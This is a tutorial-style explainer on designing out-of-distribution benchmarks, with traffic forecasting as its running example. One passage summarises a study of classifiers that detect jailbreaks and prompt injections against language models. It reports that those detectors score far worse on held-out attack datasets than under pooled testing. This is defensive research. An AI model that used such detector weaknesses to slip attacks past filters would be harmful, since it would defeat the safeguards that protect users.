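# Building and judging out-of-distribution benchmarks for machine learning

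## What an out-of-distribution benchmark measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark tests a machine-learning model on data that differ from its training data in a way the benchmark's designers chose. Designers build these benchmarks because conditions change after training. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, a speech recogniser gets callers with an unfamiliar accent, or a city closes a road. The score measures how well the model's predictions hold up under one such change.

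### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide a dataset into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. They use the validation data to make choices that training leaves open, such as the model's size and when to stop training. They don't use the test data until the end, because repeatedly checking results on them would gradually fit the model to them too and make the final score too high.

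The usual way to divide a dataset is a random split, which assigns each example to one of the parts at random. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider this good enough for testing under unchanged conditions. It cannot test more than that, because the assignment ignores what the examples contain, so the parts resemble one another in every respect, including accidental ones. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, give an example from visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. In the standard dataset, "yes" is the right answer to most questions that begin "Is there a". A random split puts this pattern in both the training and test data, so a model that answers "yes" without using the picture does well on those questions in both.

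The problem is worse when data change over time. In *Aeolus*, a dataset of about 55 million flights, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) warn that a random split of dated records can let a model learn from the future, which inflates its score, so they keep flights in date order in their own tests of delay prediction. A random split can put flights from the same stormy afternoon in both training and test data, but an airline predicting tomorrow's delays cannot train on tomorrow's flights. This problem is easy to miss when the data do not look like a time series. The case study in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) uses an ordinary table of data that drift over time, and a random split gives unrealistic scores.

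In-distribution (ID) test data come from the same source, period and population as the training data, but the developers keep them out of training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data differ in distribution from the training data in a stated way. A benchmark needs both, since an OOD score means little without an ID score to compare it with. For example, *Drift Happens* (2026) cuts its data into time slices and holds back 30% of each. The held-back examples from the slices that the model trained on give the ID score. Later slices give the OOD score, which can use every example in them because none entered training.

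### Forecasting on a sensor network

Traffic forecasting is a good running example, partly because its tests have drawn direct criticism. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* that researchers in the field validate their models over short time spans or on sensor sets they have adjusted by hand.

The standard form of the task goes back to Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*. Their METR-LA dataset holds four months of speeds from 207 detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County, averaged over five-minute intervals. The model takes the last twelve readings from every detector, which is one hour, and predicts the next twelve. With X(t) for the list of all 207 speeds at time t, and G for the road network, it computes

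[X(t−11), …, X(t); G] → [X(t+1), …, X(t+12)]

That is 2,484 numbers in and 2,484 out.

G is a graph, a set of points called nodes with links between some of them. A node is usually a traffic sensor, but in some datasets it is a city district or a bicycle station. Li and colleagues link two sensors when the distance between them by road is short enough, and give closer pairs a heavier link. They use road distance because sensors on opposite carriageways of a highway may be a few metres apart and record very different speeds. For most of their data, Wang and colleagues link any two nodes within 500 metres of each other.

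Hourly counts of taxi pick-ups or calls to a city helpline fit the same scheme. Wang and colleagues put six such urban datasets into a benchmark called ST-OOD (spatiotemporal out-of-distribution). For Chicago taxis, the training data runs from January to 19 October 2013. The ID test covers the rest of 2013, and the OOD test covers the same dates in 2014. Strictly, the ID test is also shifted, since it falls in a later season than the training data.

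### What counts as a shift

Call the input X (the last hour of readings) and the outcome Y (the next hour). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of each combination of the two. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions in training and in testing:

P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_test(X,Y)

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y can be factored as P(X)·P(Y|X) or as P(Y)·P(X|Y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) clearly sets out the standard kinds of shift, in which one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

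Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. During school holidays, for example, a road has fewer crowded mornings, but traffic on a crowded morning develops as it did before. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case for traffic signals, where volumes change and the number of vehicles in each lane differs from the numbers in training. The paper treats this as a lack of data, which more training examples can fix where they can be collected.

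Under *label shift*, also called prior probability shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Suppose Y is whether a traffic jam forms in the next hour. Jams follow 10% of hours in spring and 30% in December, but in both seasons speeds dip in 80% of the hours before a jam and in 10% of other hours. The probability of a jam after a dip is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, in spring and 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%, in December. A model fitted in spring will underestimate the probability of a jam in December.

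Under *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same hour of traffic readings is followed by different readings in the next hour. Wang and colleagues describe a district whose traffic rises and falls with that of a neighbouring district because the neighbour has a hospital. A year later, the city has demolished the hospital, opened a new one elsewhere and widened the road to it. The first district's traffic now rises and falls with traffic somewhere else, and more data from the old year would not help a model predict the new pattern.

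Papers use these names differently. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), "label shift" means that new classes appear, such as an animal missing from the training set. Taschin and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. Under that definition, P(Y) can change only if P(X) changes, so their label shift is always also a covariate shift.

Researchers also often assume which kind of shift a dataset contains. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the move from one electricity transformer to another in a different region as covariate shift. That could be right, but the two transformers may also respond differently to the same past load, which would be a different kind of shift. Large events tend to change several things at once. The pandemic cut traffic volumes and altered the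 daily pattern of travel, and *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) marks the whole span from 19 March 2020 to 15 June 2021 in its California traffic data as a change in what normal traffic looks like.

### Generalisation and detection

The term OOD covers two research problems. OOD generalisation concerns whether a model still predicts well after the data distribution shifts. OOD detection concerns whether a system can recognise that an input is unfamiliar, so that it can decline to predict or call a human. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates the difference with a driving example. A vision system trained on sunny scenes should still recognise a car in snow, which is generalisation. If a deer steps into the road and the system has no category for deer, any label it gives will be wrong, so it should detect that the input is unfamiliar and reject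 it.

The two also need different scores. Researchers grade a detector by how well it separates ID inputs from OOD inputs, regardless of how accurate the predictions are. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many popular detectors fail even to separate the inputs, because they rely on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence.

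An unfamiliar input can still be easy to predict. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested two general-purpose forecasting models, without further training, on nine shifts built from three traffic datasets. The shifts were from weekday to weekend, from peak to off-peak, and from one group of sensors to another. On seven of the nine, the models did as well or better after the shift, and in one case the error fell by 54.7%. Off-peak traffic, for example, has a different distribution from rush-hour traffic but is easier to forecast. A shift between two datasets therefore doesn't guarantee a performance drop, which is the gap between a model's OOD score and its ID score. The drop has to be measured separately. From here on, "OOD benchmark" means a test of generalisation.

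### Three measures of error

Forecasters report three numbers, and lower is better for all of them. Here, x is an actual value, x̂ is its forecast and n is the number of forecasts.

- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |x − x̂|
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ (x − x̂)²]
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (1/n) Σ |(x − x̂)/x|

Take three actual speeds of 60, 50 and 20 miles per hour, and two forecasts of them.

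| | Values | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 60, 50, 20 | | | |
| Forecast 1 | 57, 50, 26 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 11.7% |
| Forecast 2 | 57, 53, 23 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.7% |

Both forecasts miss by 3 on average. Forecast 1 has the higher RMSE because squaring gives extra weight to its one large miss, and the higher MAPE because that miss falls on the slowest road.

MAPE needs care when counts are small. If a model forecasts three calls and one comes in, the error is 200%, and if none come in, MAPE is undefined. Whether a shift appears to have harmed a model can also depend on the measure. Wang and colleagues tested STID, a forecasting model, on New York helpline calls. From the training year to the next, its MAE rose by a quarter, from 2.09 to 2.61, but its MAPE improved from 60.1% to 56.4%.

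How to handle missing readings is another choice that is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues left them out of all three averages for the Los Angeles speeds. Bishi and colleagues follow the common convention and treat a recorded zero as missing. That is sensible for a highway detector, but zero is a real outcome in an hourly count of bicycle hires.

### Models that know the sensor and models that do not

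A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a basic neural network made of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a non-linear function. In traffic forecasting, an MLP can predict a sensor's next twelve readings from its past twelve, using the same weights for every sensor. A graph neural network (GNN) also uses the same weights for every sensor, or node, but includes data from neighbouring nodes in each node's calculation, as *Taming Local Effects in Graph-based Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2023) explains. A node embedding is a short list of numbers that the model learns separately for each sensor and uses as an extra input.

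Two traffic sensors can record the same readings for an hour and then diverge because one stands just before a bridge where traffic backs up every evening. An MLP that receives only those readings must give both sensors the same forecast, but embeddings let it distinguish them. STID, from *Spatial-Temporal Identity* (2022), is essentially an MLP with learned embeddings for each sensor and for the time, and it competes well with much more complex graph models.

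The drawback is that the embedding is fitted to one sensor as it behaved during training. A sensor outside the training network has no embedding, a gap that *TopoST* (2026) tries to fill by computing one from the surrounding graph. According to *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2023), a model whose weights are all shared can forecast for new sensors immediately, while a model with node-specific parts needs those parts fitted to the new sensors first.

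Models can also make large errors on old sensors. On California traffic flow, Wang and colleagues recorded an MAE of 14.27 for STID in the ID test and 36.76 in the OOD test, which used data from a later year. When they removed the node embedding, leaving a plain MLP, the errors were 16.07 and 16.23. The embedding reduced the error by about two vehicles per reading in the ID test but more than doubled it in the OOD test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance on the embeddings. That is plausible, but the pattern does not hold everywhere. On Chicago taxi pick-ups, STID still did better than the plain MLP in the following year, with an error of 19.74 against 22.22.

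Someone relying on an ID test alone would have chosen STID on both datasets. On the OOD test, STID is no longer the best choice for the California sensors, but that test covers only a change of year on sensors the model had seen in training, not new sensors or other regions. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on how researchers evaluate language technology, makes the general point that how data is split into training and test sets determines which kind of generalisation a score measures. Whether designers split by date, by place or by hand, they should be able to write down the claim they are testing before anyone trains a model, in the form "a model trained on A still works on B, where B differs from A in this respect".

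## Choosing the shift and writing the split rule

A claim such as "a model trained on A still works on B" becomes a benchmark when a split rule assigns every example to A or B. Designers can base the rule on recorded information, such as the camera or the year, or on a property they measure themselves. They can also hold out one data source at a time for testing, or have a program search for a test set unlike the training set. Another option is to keep an ordinary split and corrupt the test inputs.

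### Splitting by recorded metadata

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, includes photographs from camera traps, which take a short burst of pictures when something moves. The model has to identify the animal from 182 classes, including "no animal", which is the right answer for about 35% of the pictures. Each picture comes with the camera's ID, the burst's ID and the date. The split rule puts some cameras in training and others in the test, so the benchmark tests whether a model will work on newly installed cameras.

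A random split would put pictures from the same burst in both the training and test sets. It would also reward a model for learning that the camera by the river mostly photographs deer, which doesn't help at a new site.

Other datasets in the collection use the same kind of rule with a different unit. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) lists four of them:

| Data | Unit held out whole | Units in training | Units in test |
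|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-trap photographs | Camera | 243 | 48 |
| Satellite images of land use | Year | 11 | 4 |
| Microscope images of tissue | Hospital | 3 | 1 |
| Satellite images for estimating poverty | Country | 14 | 5 |

Splitting by metadata is attractive mainly because the shift corresponds to one that happens in practice, such as a hospital adopting a model trained on other hospitals' data. Anyone can also check the rule against the records.

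The drawback of splitting by camera ID is that the background, light and mix of animals all change together, so you can't tell from a drop in accuracy which change caused it. With a single test hospital, the score may also depend on that hospital's peculiarities. The same problems arise with held-out traffic sensors and with test periods taken from a later year.

Test data with a new group label may still resemble the training data. For example, chemists often group molecules by their core structure, or scaffold, and hold out whole groups. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) cites evidence that molecules with different scaffolds are often similar, so a test on new scaffolds can be easier than it looks.

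### Leaving one source out in turn

One remedy for a single unrepresentative test source is to give every source a turn. With K sources D₁ to D_K, the developer trains K models. Model i learns from every source except Dᵢ, and its score is

scoreᵢ = Metric(f trained on all sources except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied this to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. These include jailbreaks, which try to get a language model to break its safety rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. The classifier is a logistic regression on activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. It turns a weighted sum of the activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model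 from Meta, into a probability that the prompt is malicious.

The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, cuts them into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. Leaving out one dataset at a time gave 0.912. In other words, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other language models showed the same pattern:

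| Activations from | Cross-validation AUC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Pooled random splits hid the difference because a prompt's source nearly determines its label. Six of the 18 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, and these eleven supply 61% of the prompts. A classifier that could only recognise the dataset would be right on about 90% of all prompts by answering with that dataset's more common label. Recognising the dataset is also easy. A second classifier, which Fomin trained to identify the source from the same activations, was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

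In cross-validation, every dataset appears in both training and test, so recognizing an example's source helps the classifier. It helps just as much on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, where the AUC was 0.997. When a whole dataset is left out of training, the classifier gets no labeled examples in its style.

This account is probably incomplete, because the gap also appears in datasets that mix both kinds of prompt. On one that is half malicious, accuracy fell from 94.5% on its own test set to 69.1% when Fomin left the dataset out of training. Removing 14 features that looked like markers of particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points out of 100, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and training the classifier to ignore the source, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

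Results also varied widely between datasets and between classifiers, which the average doesn't show. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful help, but when each was left out of training in turn, the Llama classifier caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. On a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, it caught 99%, while the classifier built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

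The designer chooses what counts as a source, and that choice changes the result. When Fomin left out all the harmful-request datasets together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%, since training no longer included similar datasets, such as AdvBench when the test set was HarmBench. Leaving out one dataset at a time suits someone who expects familiar attacks in an unfamiliar format, while leaving out the whole group suits someone who expects new kinds of attack.

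Leaving sources out has two practical weaknesses. It needs K rounds of training, which take little compute for logistic regression but a lot for a large network, and it doesn't hold out whatever the sources share. About 10% of Fomin's prompts are exact copies that occur in more than one harmless dataset. Holding out one of those datasets leaves the copies in another, so the 0.912 is, if anything, slightly too high. Fomin also warns that the method measures a fixed shift, while real attackers adapt to the filter.

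### Re-splitting a dataset by a measured property

Datasets don't record many interesting differences between examples. Driving datasets, for instance, rarely label how dangerous a scene is. A designer can compute such a property for every example and hold out one end of its range.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, write this as two functions. Let S be the set of all examples. A characterisation function c gives each example s a description e = c(s), and a splitting function f assigns each description to one side:

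c: S → E  f: E → {SEEN, UNSEEN}

SEEN examples serve for training and validation and UNSEEN ones for the OOD test. Take ten days of traffic data from one city:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Crashes | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose f marks the 20% of days with the highest c(s) as UNSEEN. If c(s) is rainfall, the test days are 4 and 7, and the model trains only on days with at most 3 mm of rain. If c(s) is the number of crashes, the test days are 3 and 8. Changing only c therefore gives two tests with no day in common. The split also depends on the other days in the dataset. If we added a stormy month, day 7 would move into training.

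Navarro and colleagues applied the scheme to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which a model predicts where road users will go next. They built three benchmarks around the vehicle that would be driving itself:

- *BackgroundAgents* counts the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to that vehicle, and holds out the 15% of scenes with the most.
- *EgoSafeShift* computes a score for how much danger the vehicle must anticipate, and holds out the top 15%.
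- *Environments* turns each road map into a graph, clusters the graphs by shape and holds out the most distinct clusters. Many of these turned out to be straight, simple roads.

They also made a control by splitting the same scenes at random. They measured the distance between the actual endpoint and the nearest of six predicted endpoints, and how often a predicted path came too close to another road user. The table gives the average change from SEEN to UNSEEN scenes across five models:

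| Split | Endpoint error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random control | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| EgoSafeShift | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Environments | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The random split, which served as a control, changed the errors by under 1%, so the larger changes come from the choice of scenes. With the same models and the same source of data, a developer who cares about collisions would see a serious problem in EgoSafeShift and an improvement in BackgroundAgents.

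BackgroundAgents is the least clean of the three because it changes two things at once. Its test scenes are crowded, and the irrelevant road users have been deleted from them. The deletion may explain part of the fall in collisions, since it leaves fewer vehicles to hit.

Navarro and colleagues point out that the test sets share few scenes. The number of scenes in both sets divided by the number in either is 1% for BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift and 8–9% for the other pairs. But two independent random draws of 15% of the scenes would overlap by about 8% (0.0225 / 0.2775), so the different pattern of errors is better evidence that the benchmarks test different things.

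Re-splitting needs no new data and keeps the sensors and recording format constant, but it cannot test anything the dataset never recorded. The property used to split the data is also only as good as the formula behind it, and a formula can accidentally select on the outcome. Larson and Shah sorted pairs of sentences by how similar in meaning people had judged them to be, which is the number their model had to predict, and tested on the most similar pairs. The error rose to 1.38 times its value on a random split, and this increase largely reflects how badly the model extrapolates beyond the scores it has seen. A traffic benchmark that held out the slowest hours would have the same problem.

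### Searching for the split that maximises the difference

A designer can define a distance between training and test sets and have a program search for a split that makes it large, instead of picking a property to split on. VQA-CP, a re-split of visual question answering data in which the usual answers differ between training and test, was made this way.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known version. Compositional generalisation means understanding new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who understands "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" can also understand "Who produced Inception?". Keysers and colleagues call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. They wanted each atom to be as common in training as in test, and the frequencies of the compounds to differ as much as possible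 between the two.

Their measure of similarity is the Chernoff coefficient. If item k makes up a share p_k of the training set and q_k of the test set, then

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α)

It is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two sets have nothing in common. With V for the training set, W for the test set, and F_A and F_C for the shares of atoms and compounds, the two divergences are

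D_A = 1 − C_0.5(F_A(V)‖F_A(W))  D_C = 1 − C_0.1(F_C(V)‖F_C(W))

For a small case, take two question forms, "Who …?" and "Did …?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". Count only these four atoms and the four ways of pairing them. (The real method also counts larger combinations, and weights them to avoid counting overlapping ones twice.)

| | Who + direct | Who + produce | Did + direct | Did + produce | D_A | D_C |
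|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | | |
| Training set with all four pairs | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0 | 0.07 |
| Training set with two pairs missing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.77 |

In both training sets, each form and each verb appears in half of the questions, exactly as in the test set, so D_A is 0. For the training set with all four pairs,

C_0.1 = 2 × (0.4^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) + 2 × (0.1^0.1 × 0.4^0.9) = 2 × 0.115 + 2 × 0.348 = 0.93

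and D_C = 0.07. When two pairs are missing, their terms are zero and the sum is 2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) = 0.23, so D_C is 0.77. The exponent 0.1 produces this jump. It makes D_C depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and only slightly on how often.

Their search starts with empty training and test sets. At each step it adds the example that keeps D_A and D_C closest to the target values, and it sometimes removes an example to escape a local optimum. Because some choices are random, repeated runs produce different splits. Keysers and colleagues ran the search on Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a dataset they generated from rules, which has 239,357 questions, each paired with the database query that answers it. The search kept D_A at 0.02 or below and reached a D_C of about 0.7, compared with 0 for a random split.

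Three small neural networks from 2019, trained from scratch, got 97–99% of queries right on the random split and 15–19% on the searched splits. Far larger pretrained models have since appeared. The more lasting result was that accuracy fell steadily as D_C rose, which suggested that D_C measures how hard a split is.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found the opposite relation. They used SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "look opposite left twice" that a model translates into a sequence of actions. In one experiment, the verb "jump" appeared in training only on its own, and the test used it in longer commands. They kept this test fixed and added up to 90 invented verbs to the training data, keeping the training set about the same size. Accuracy on "jump" rose from near zero to as much as 93%, and D_C rose with it,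 with a correlation of 0.94.

The toy case shows how this can happen. If we replace half the questions in the training set that has all four pairs with questions that use a new verb, "edit", D_C rises from 0.07 to 0.14 and D_A from 0 to 0.15, because more of the training data has no counterpart in the test. The test is unchanged, and every pair in it still occurs in training. A higher divergence can therefore mean a test with more novelty or a training set with more variety. Moisio and colleagues conclude that D_C is too vague to rank splits in general. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine the CFQ result, because Keysers and colleagues drew every split from one dataset and kept the atoms matched.

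The search also requires data that can be broken into atoms, which is easy when rules generate the questions. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to questions that people wrote. It takes the atoms from each question's database query, where "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. It requires only that every atom occur at least once in training.

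Other data can be split without defining atoms if a neural network first gives each example an embedding, with similar embeddings for similar examples. Larson and Shah built Splytters, an open-source library with 31 methods for splitting data using these embeddings. The adversarial methods make training and test sets unlike each other, for example by testing on whole clusters, isolated points or the examples farthest from the average. The overlap methods do the reverse and give an optimistic score, and the balanced methods match the two sets.

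On five text-classification datasets, the adversarial methods lowered accuracy by up to 36.1 points compared with a random split, while two control methods changed it by at most 0.5 points. But a test set that differs from the training set may be no harder. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, one method produced training and test sets that a classifier could tell apart with an AUC of 0.995, yet the drop in accuracy was 0.0 points. The method had mostly separated short sentences, averaging 7 words, from long ones, averaging 15, and the model handled both equally well.

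A dataset that differs from the training data is not always harder, so some designers select for difficulty directly. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose whole datasets this way in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. For sentiment analysis, they trained a language model on Amazon reviews and tested it on six other datasets. They discarded candidates too similar to the training data and gave priority to those on which the model did worst. They chose DynaSent (47% accuracy), SemEval (50%) and SST (75%). The model scored between 89% and 96% on the rejected datasets, and 91% on Amazon itself.

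The chosen datasets average 57%, and all six average 75%. The benchmark is a good source of difficult cases, but it cannot show how often a change of dataset harms a model, because Yuan and colleagues picked changes that harmed models. Two of the rejected datasets have no neutral class, which makes them easier and is a separate reason to leave them out.

The number of available splitting methods creates a similar risk. Larson and Shah warn that with 31 methods, anyone can find a split that makes a model look worse or better. Even within one method, changing the number of clusters from 5 to 200 moved the performance drop by a median of 15.9 points across 12 datasets. Larson and Shah recommend always reporting results on the random split too, along with the method, its settings and the random seeds. They also note that the outlying examples an adversarial split puts in the test set may come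 from under-represented groups or dialects. A model meant for use should therefore train on all the data.

### Corrupting or perturbing the inputs

A designer can also change the inputs without changing the split. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) did this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying ordinary damage, such as noise, to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Such damage differs from adversarial perturbations, which an attacker calculates to cause the worst possible error.

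An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), sets out the scoring. There are 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, or 75 in all. For each type, the corruption error is the classifier's error rate summed over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

CE = Σₛ E(model, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s)

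ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to images at five severities each, and its rules bar developers from training on any of the 75 combinations. A model's corruption error is the sum of its error rates at the five severities divided by the same sum for AlexNet. If a model's error rates are 20, 25, 35, 50 and 70% and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, the corruption error is 200/350, or 57%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps one very destructive corruption from dominating the average over all 15.

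Corrupting the test inputs gives the designer more control than any split. The same photograph appears clean and damaged, so any drop in accuracy comes from the damage alone, and testing several severity levels shows where a model starts to fail. For a traffic forecaster, one could blank out one reading in ten from the past hour and leave the hour to be predicted untouched. The method covers only damage that someone can simulate, though, so blanking out readings reveals little about how the forecaster would handle a new bridge.

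A corruption is also out of distribution only relative to some training data. According to *LAION-C* (2025), most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution for models trained on images scraped from the web, which already include blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Recent models score close to the ceiling, and it is unclear whether they generalise better or have seen the test distortions in training. *LAION-C* offers six new types of distortion designed to be unfamiliar to these models, and tests people on them for comparison. The rule against training on the 75 corruptions is hard to enforce for web-scraped data because nobody chose the images one by one.

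### Letting the intended use decide

The same camera-trap photographs could support several benchmarks, depending on the split. Assigning whole bursts to training or test at random would test the model on new pictures from the existing cameras. Holding out cameras would test it at new installations, holding out the latest dates would test it on next season, and holding out the darkest pictures would test it at night. A charity that wants to lend its model to other parks needs the held-out-camera score, but that score is of little use to a park that never moves its cameras.

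Dhar and colleagues reach the same view from the literature on language technology. They find no single right choice between random and adversarial splits, and advise choosing by the purpose of the evaluation. They also list studies in which the ranking of systems changed with the split. The ranking also changed in the driving benchmarks, where Wayformer had the best overall accuracy score on the random control and on BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift, but AutoBot, a much smaller model, beat it on Environments.

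Searched splits are useful for finding where a model breaks. They are a poor guide to the error rate users will see, because data in deployment isn't selected by a program to be as unlike past data as possible. A metadata split or a leave-one-source-out test is usually better for estimating that rate, provided its units resemble those in deployment.

Whichever construction a designer chooses, the rule should be specific enough for someone else to rebuild the split. A rule for wet weather could read: "Of the 365 days in 2025, the test days are the 55 with the most rain at the airport gauge. Days with equal rainfall go in date order. The control is 55 days drawn at random with seed 1." A rule like "We test on rainy days" would leave the gauge, the threshold and the treatment of ties unspecified, so a designer could choose them after seeing the scores.

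## Setting the time gap and the length of the test window

Forecasting benchmarks usually split their data by date, with earlier data for training and later data for testing. Splitting by date leaves open how long the gap between the training and test data should be, how long the test period should last and which conditions it should include.

People who call an evaluation short may mean the gap between training and testing, the test window, or the total span of the data. Wang and colleagues, who built the ST-OOD benchmark, object that the usual datasets test models only a few weeks after training. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the same group objects that the training and test data together typically span only three months. A 12-day test that begins a year after training would fix the short gap but not the short test window.

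### Gap, length and coverage

The time gap is the interval between the end of the training data and the start of the test window. A longer gap gives roads and habits more time to change. The length of the window mainly affects precision, since an average over many days is less affected by a few unusual ones. The window's coverage is the set of conditions that occur in it, such as seasons, public holidays and storms. A score is a poor guide to performance in conditions that never occurred during the test.

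A designer can change one of these without changing the others. Here are four possible test windows for a model trained on all of 2023:

| Test window | Time gap | Days | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 January 2024 | None | 12 | Winter and New Year |
| 1–12 August 2024 | 7 months | 12 | Summer holidays |
| The 15th of every month in 2024 | 2 weeks | 12 | All seasons, almost no holidays |
| All of 2024 | None | 366 | All seasons and holidays |

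The 12 days in August and the 12 scattered days give equally long tests, but only the scattered days include winter.

Rare events are the hardest for a test window to cover. Suppose a severe storm hits a city on any given day with probability 3 in 365. A 12-day window has a 9% chance of including at least one storm, and a one-year window has a 95% chance. Even a year would probably contain only a few storm days, so a designer who cares about storms should collect storm days from many years and score them separately.

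Lengthening the test window can also change which shift the benchmark tests. If a model is trained only on data from July and August and tested on a whole year, the test data includes conditions absent from training, such as autumn rain and December shopping. The score then combines the effect of time since training with the effect of season. A year-long test therefore needs either at least a year of training data or an explicit statement that the results include seasonal effects.

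### How long the usual traffic tests last

Traffic detectors in these datasets report every five minutes, or 288 times a day. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) lists the lengths of the most widely used datasets. One of them, PEMS08, records traffic flow at 170 detectors in Southern California and has 17,856 time steps, or 62 days. Researchers split it in date order into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which is about 37, 12 and 12 days, all in July and August 2016.

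The same arithmetic gives these figures for the other traffic datasets. METR-LA and PEMS-BAY hold speeds and the rest hold flows.

| Dataset | Total days | Time gap (validation days) | Test days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 119 | 12 | 24 |
| PEMS-BAY | 181 | 18 | 36 |
| PEMS03 | 91 | 18 | 18 |
| PEMS04 | 59 | 12 | 12 |
| PEMS07 | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| PEMS08 | 62 | 12 | 12 |

Only the validation days separate training from testing. Developers use those days to choose between versions of a model, so the version they pick already suits conditions up to just before the test. This leaves almost no time gap between the test and the data that influenced the model.

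PedalMe, a dataset of weekly deliveries that researchers also use to compare graph models, is shorter still. It has 36 weekly values for each of 15 nodes, and Martin and colleagues test on the last 10%, which is three or four weeks. The graph model TDE-GNN had a mean squared error of 0.71, and the next best model had 1.37. The difference may be real, but it is based on at most 60 values from a single month.

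Martin and colleagues calculated a margin of about ±0.05 for TDE-GNN's results by training the model ten times from different random starting points. This margin accounts for the randomness of training but not for the choice of test weeks, because all ten runs were tested on the same weeks.

A test set with more readings does not necessarily cover a longer period. A dataset of weekly chickenpox cases in the same audit has only 20 nodes, but it runs for 522 weeks, so its last 10% covers a full year. That test set has about 1,000 readings, compared with about 607,000 for PEMS08.

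### Why thousands of readings can hold little evidence

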